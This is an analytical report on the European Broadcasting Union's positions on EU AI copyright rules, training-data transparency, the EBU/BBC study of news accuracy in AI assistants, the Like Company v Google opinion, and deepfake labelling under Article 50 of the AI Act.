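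Programmes are harder to trace than articles. If the developer took the broadcaster's clips from a video platform, the list would show the platform's domain, not the broadcaster's. If the developer licensed an archive from another media company, it would disclose in the summary that it had licensing deals, but it would not have to name the partner or the price. The summary would therefore be of little help to a broadcaster trying to set a fee for its own deal.

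In October 2023 the EBU complained that media organisations could not find out whether a model used their content. Owners of large websites will now often be able to find this out from the training-data summary. The summary rarely provides enough information for a lawsuit, and it does little for the EBU's other aims on data use. Broadcasters get somewhat better control over crawlers, at least those of companies that signed the code, but neither document gives them a right to be paid or to negotiate before training begins.

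### The rightsholders' rejection

Other rightsholders objected throughout the drafting. On 27 January 2025, 16 organisations wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about the second draft (IMPALA, *Coalition of rightholder organisations share serious concerns about the 2nd draft*, 2025). They complained that developers would only have to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access, although the copyright directive makes lawful access a condition of mining. They also objected to the preference for robots.txt and argued that the draft template would not let rightsholders assess whether a developer had used their content.

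By 28 March the coalition had grown to 38 organisations, and its language had become harsher. The members wrote in IMPALA's *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft."

After the final documents came out, the European Writers' Council urged member states to improve them or object in *EWC'S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025). On 30 July, 40 organisations rejected the whole package in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). They called it "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives", said the drafters had largely ignored their feedback, and asked the Commission to revisit it.

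The claim about feedback is only partly fair. In March the coalition had objected that developers would not have to disclose how they comply with opt-outs or resolve the complaints they receive. The final code has commitments on both points, although the one on complaints is vague. It also drops the "reasonable efforts" wording from the measure on lawful access. But robots.txt is still the only opt-out format that signatories must follow unconditionally. The final code is also weaker than the second draft on datasets from other companies, because it no longer asks developers to seek assurances from the supplier.

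The EBU signed none of the three statements. News Media Europe signed all three, and associations of journalists, screenwriters and producers signed those of March and July. The EBU has given no public reason for not signing, and its absence does not show that it was satisfied with the package.

The EBU may be missing from the three lists of signatories partly because its members both own and use copyright material, but this is inference. Many of the signatories represent people from whom EBU members buy rights. The EBU also runs an "AI Sandbox" where members can develop systems from open-source models, and strict duties for developers might make some of those models harder to get. ACT, the association of commercial broadcasters, is also missing from all three lists, although it signs joint papers with the EBU on other subjects, so the reason is less likely to be peculiar to public service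 media. The reason could also be more mundane, such as the time it takes to get more than a hundred members to agree on a text.

### The case for the compromise, and enforcement

*Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in January 2025 officials involved in the drafting argued that the code's rules had to be abstract because they would apply to many sectors, from music to text. That is a reasonable defence of flexible opt-out formats, but a weaker one of the gap on third-party datasets, which affects every sector.

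The chairs also wanted a code that companies could follow. In a note to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they described the draft as keeping the core of the earlier ones "in a simplified and clearer form". Bruegel (2025), an economics think tank in Brussels, criticised the same draft from the other side, calling it "unnecessarily restrictive" on copyright because it limited the material available for training.

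Because signing is voluntary, the Commission had to make the code attractive to developers. It promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. If the copyright chapter had been much stricter, more companies might have refused to sign, as Meta did. The Commission didn't have to make the template attractive, since developers are required to use it. The main argument for requiring less detail in the template is the protection of trade secrets.

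Signatories that acted in good faith also had a one-year grace period, according to *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, a notice from NEMO, a network of museum organisations. The grace period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine providers was due to begin. It is not clear whether the Commission has since acted against anyone over a copyright policy or a training-data summary.

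Summaries for older models are not due until August 2027. Developers have already retired some early chatbot models, so broadcasters may never get a summary of the data used to train them.

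## What does the EBU want on AI news answers, copyright reform and labelling?

The EU's code of practice and the training-data summary have little effect on how chatbots present the news. The EBU has addressed that issue mainly through a separate campaign, News Integrity in the Age of AI, which it launched in May 2025 with the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA).

### The five principles

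The EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) sets out five principles:

1. Developers may use news content in generative AI models and tools only if its originator authorises this.
2. When others benefit from up-to-date, high-quality news, they must fairly recognise its value.
3. Accuracy and attribution matter, and people must be able to see and reach the original source behind an AI answer.
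4. AI tools will benefit from drawing on many different news media.
5. Technology companies should enter a formal dialogue with news organisations to develop standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

The first principle goes well beyond EU law because it would replace the opt-out with a duty to ask first. It also covers both training a model and looking up articles to answer a chatbot user's question.

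The second principle is vaguer. Fair recognition could mean a fee, but an AI company could argue that a credit and a link are enough. According to Digital Watch, the EBU's own position includes "due remuneration". The principle's wording may be softer because of the number of organisations that had to accept it. Broadcasters' associations from North America and the Asia-Pacific region endorsed the principles, as did a Latin American television news alliance and the magazine publishers' association FIPP.

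The EBU and WAN-IFRA want the principles to become a "joint code of practice", which would be a voluntary agreement between media and technology companies. Signing it would not help a company show that it complies with the AI Act, because it is separate from the EU's code of July 2025. The EBU therefore has little to offer AI companies for signing except its members' goodwill and access to their content.

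### The study of AI assistants

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) provided evidence on accuracy and attribution for the campaign. Twenty-two public service media organisations in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

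Journalists at the participating organisations then rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. In all, 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to the common questions.

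They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, and includes answers with no sources as well as claims that the cited source did not support. The results varied a lot between assistants:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
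| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure of 45% would have been about a third. Gemini had the worst sourcing but the fewest significant factual problems, so the 45% does not measure how often assistants get the news wrong. The study found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, counting misquotations as well as factual errors.

The journalists worked for organisations with an interest in the result, although the anonymous ratings and later checks reduce this problem. The questions included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely make. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the answers people get with the blocks in place may be better or worse.

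The assistants had already improved by then. The BBC had run a similar test for a study published in February 2025, and the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. By October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5. According to Advanced Television, the EBU was still using the 45% figure in July 2026, when it called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies on the accuracy of news. The figure is weak evidence about the assistants people were using by that time.

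Reuters asked the companies for comment, and its story in The Express Tribune (2025) quoted some of their earlier statements. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to solve the problem of hallucinations, meaning false or misleading output. Perplexity said on its website that one of its research modes was 93.9% factually accurate. DW, the German international broadcaster and a participant in the study, quoted OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT helped users find good content through clear links and attribution. OpenAI had said this in February about the BBC's first study.

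The study tested the accuracy and sourcing of answers, not whether the training was lawful. A chatbot could credit every broadcaster correctly or misquote them whether or not its developer had trained it lawfully.

The EBU and BBC used the results to argue for more control over whether and how assistants use publishers' content. They also wanted citations in an agreed format, with prominent links, and asked regulators to consider how easily people can find public service content in assistants. They preferred industry-led solutions. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information.

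A broadcaster that blocks an AI assistant from using its material can hardly expect a prominent place in the assistant's answers. A licence could secure both control and prominence, but only if the AI company wants the material enough to accept the broadcaster's conditions.

### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's review

On 10 March 2026, Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI* (2026). The resolution is not binding, but it supports much of what the EBU wants.

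The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for news media to have an effective opt-out from AI training, and for AI companies to get the owner's express consent for later uses, such as retrieving an article to answer a question. The News Integrity campaign goes further than Parliament on training, because it asks for authorisation in both cases.

MEPs also asked the Commission to explore extending related rights, including those of news broadcasters, to these later uses. This could matter a lot to EBU members. The current press publishers' right covers publications that consist mainly of written journalism, so a broadcaster's news site may qualify but a television bulletin probably doesn't. Broadcasters' right in their recordings may not cover a chatbot's written summary of a bulletin.

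MEPs also wanted the Commission to consider making AI companies compensate news outlets whose traffic and revenue they demonstrably divert, and to look for a way to pay for past uses of protected works. They wanted the law to presume that a developer had used a work if the developer failed to meet its transparency duties. Twelve rightsholder organisations, not including the EBU, had asked for a similar presumption in 2023.

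MEPs suggested that the EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, manage a list of opt-outs, which conflicts with EBU members' united opposition to a central register in 2021. The European Commission said in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it was finishing a study of a register that would identify works by their digital fingerprints. Such a register might recognise a broadcaster's clip on someone else's website. It is unclear whether the EBU still objects to a central register.

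The digital rights group COMMUNIA was less pleased with the resolution. In *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026), it called the text "incoherent" and criticised its provisions on press publishers' and media content.

The Commission's call for evidence, open until 25 June 2026, covered both a review of the 2019 copyright directive and a possible separate law on a few copyright problems (European Commission, 2026). A proposal for the separate law could come in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). The Commission's autumn consultation, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, had sections on AI licensing, enforcement and imitations of performers. It also covered piracy of time-sensitive content, which concerns the EBU because it negotiates sports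 rights.

No EBU submission to either exercise has been found, although the Commission's feedback portal may hold one. The EBU's 2025 principles are clear about consent but don't specify whether the EBU wants a new right, a stronger opt-out or a duty to pay, or whether it prefers individual or collective licences.

Other media associations have been more specific, without the EBU:

- VAUNET (2026), which represents private media companies in Germany, wants the Commission to strengthen the copyright directive in particular places instead of reopening it as a whole.
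- In News Media Europe's *Call for Evidence* (2026), the publishers' association argues that sustainable journalism depends on press publishers regaining control.
- ACT's *AI Principles for Broadcasters* (2026) calls for direct and voluntary licensing, because producers and broadcasters usually hold the exclusive rights in audiovisual works.

The EBU's support for contractual flexibility suggests that it would also favour voluntary deals, but this is an inference from its general copyright policy.

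### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of these questions before the Commission proposes a law. The Hungarian firm Like Company, which runs free news sites funded by advertising, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. One of the firm's articles described a singer's wish to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and public criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article, according to Rijo's *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026).

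The Hungarian court asked about both training and chatbot answers. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles and considered that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He therefore advised the Court of Justice of the EU not to answer the questions on training, according to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

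Szpunar still took the view that the mining exception generally permits training. In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) cautioned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional. The EBU had leaned towards a narrower reading of the exception in 2021. If the Court adopted Szpunar's view, broadcasters would have to rely on opting out, and the campaign's demand for prior authorisation would need a new law.

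Szpunar was more open to claims about answers. In his view, a chatbot can infringe a publisher's rights if it gets around an effective technical barrier to reach an article, or if its answer copies the article's way of telling the story so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still use the facts. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps against it.

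For public broadcasters, a block on bots would matter more than a paywall. Szpunar's test covers barriers to extracting an article as well as barriers to reading it. A robots.txt file might not qualify, because it is an instruction that crawlers can ignore.

The test offers less protection against accurate summaries in new words, even if they draw away a broadcaster's audience. It also does not address inaccuracy in itself. The imaginary dolphin pool would count as a serious error in the EBU's study, but Szpunar thought Like Company's example probably did not infringe the company's rights.

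Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who make articles freely available implicitly allow chatbots to reuse them. Subsidiaries of Google, Meta and Spotify, among others, challenged a Belgian law that sets up negotiations between press publishers and online services and gives authors and performers a right to payment.

In that case, Szpunar advised on 19 November that a government may supervise the negotiations and require online services to provide the information needed to work out a price. But publishers must be able to refuse permission or grant it for free, and neither side can be required to sign a contract, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). A law on this model would help publishers negotiate but would not guarantee them a fee.

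A right to refuse is also of little use to a publisher that cannot afford to exercise it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objected that the Like Company opinion assumes that publishers can bargain, although no competition authority has found that they can. Online media have lost traffic as AI summaries replace lists of links, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026).

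The judges began deliberating in November, and no judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

### The letter on labels

The EBU wants AI companies to disclose more about their training data and news answers, but it wants its own members to label AI-made media less than the Commission's draft guidelines would require.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use it, such as broadcasters, must tell the audience when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, which broadly means AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or creative work, the notice can take a form that does not spoil the work. Broadcasters' duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

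The Commission published draft guidelines on the rule in May 2026. On 17 June the EBU and seven other groups, including ACT and VAUNET, wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the Commission. The EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) lists three requests:

- The definition of a deepfake should cover only content with a real risk of deception, and should exclude fiction that deceives nobody.
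- The rules on timing should not require a continuous or persistent label.
- Labelling standards should be proportionate and technically workable, and should take account of the limits of human perception and of broadcasters' editorial responsibility.

Sophia Wistehube, senior legal counsel at the EBU, argued that broadcasters could end up labelling so much harmless content that people would stop noticing the labels, even where they mattered most. This is plausible, especially for dramas full of visual effects, but the EBU's announcement contains no evidence of how many labels it would take. Labelling too little is also risky, because viewers may assume that unlabelled content is real.

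The request on timing is harder to reconcile with the EBU's earlier argument. In 2022 it pointed out that people often start watching halfway through a programme. Those viewers may miss the notice unless the label stays on screen.

It is unconfirmed whether the final guidelines met any of the three requests. The EBU also helped its members prepare for the rule as it stood. The programme for its *Joint session* on audio and radio included a talk on how VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, was applying the disclosure rules.

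### Is there a double standard?

The EBU could be accused of wanting more disclosure from AI companies than from its own members. ACT, one of its partners in the letter, asks in its *AI Principles for AVMS* (2026) for "meaningful transparency" when others use broadcasters' content, and for proportionate regulation that respects editorial control when broadcasters use AI themselves.

The comparison is only partly fair, because the two duties cover different things. The training-data summary shows copyright owners what went into a model, while a label under Article 50 shows viewers or listeners that AI made or altered what a broadcaster published. Wanting a detailed summary so that owners can enforce their rights is consistent with wanting fewer labels so that audiences notice the important ones.

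The source credits that the EBU wants in AI answers are more like labels, since both concern output. The EBU wants AI-generated material that draws on the news to show the original source, but worries that labels will lose their meaning if they appear often. Readers can follow a credit to check the answer, which a warning doesn't let them do.

The EBU replies that broadcasters already follow strict editorial standards and take responsibility for what they publish. This is a real safeguard, because people know whom to complain to if a programme misleads them, and a regulator can often act. But it doesn't help viewers know whether a realistic scene is genuine. They may be no more able to judge that from the screen than a broadcaster is to identify a model's training data from its answers.

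For text, the AI Act already reflects the EBU's argument. A publisher must disclose that AI wrote a text informing the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act has no such exemption for deepfakes, presumably because realistic pictures and sound are more likely to deceive. The Commission can take editorial responsibility into account when it interprets the rule, but exempting broadcasters' deepfakes altogether would require changing the law.
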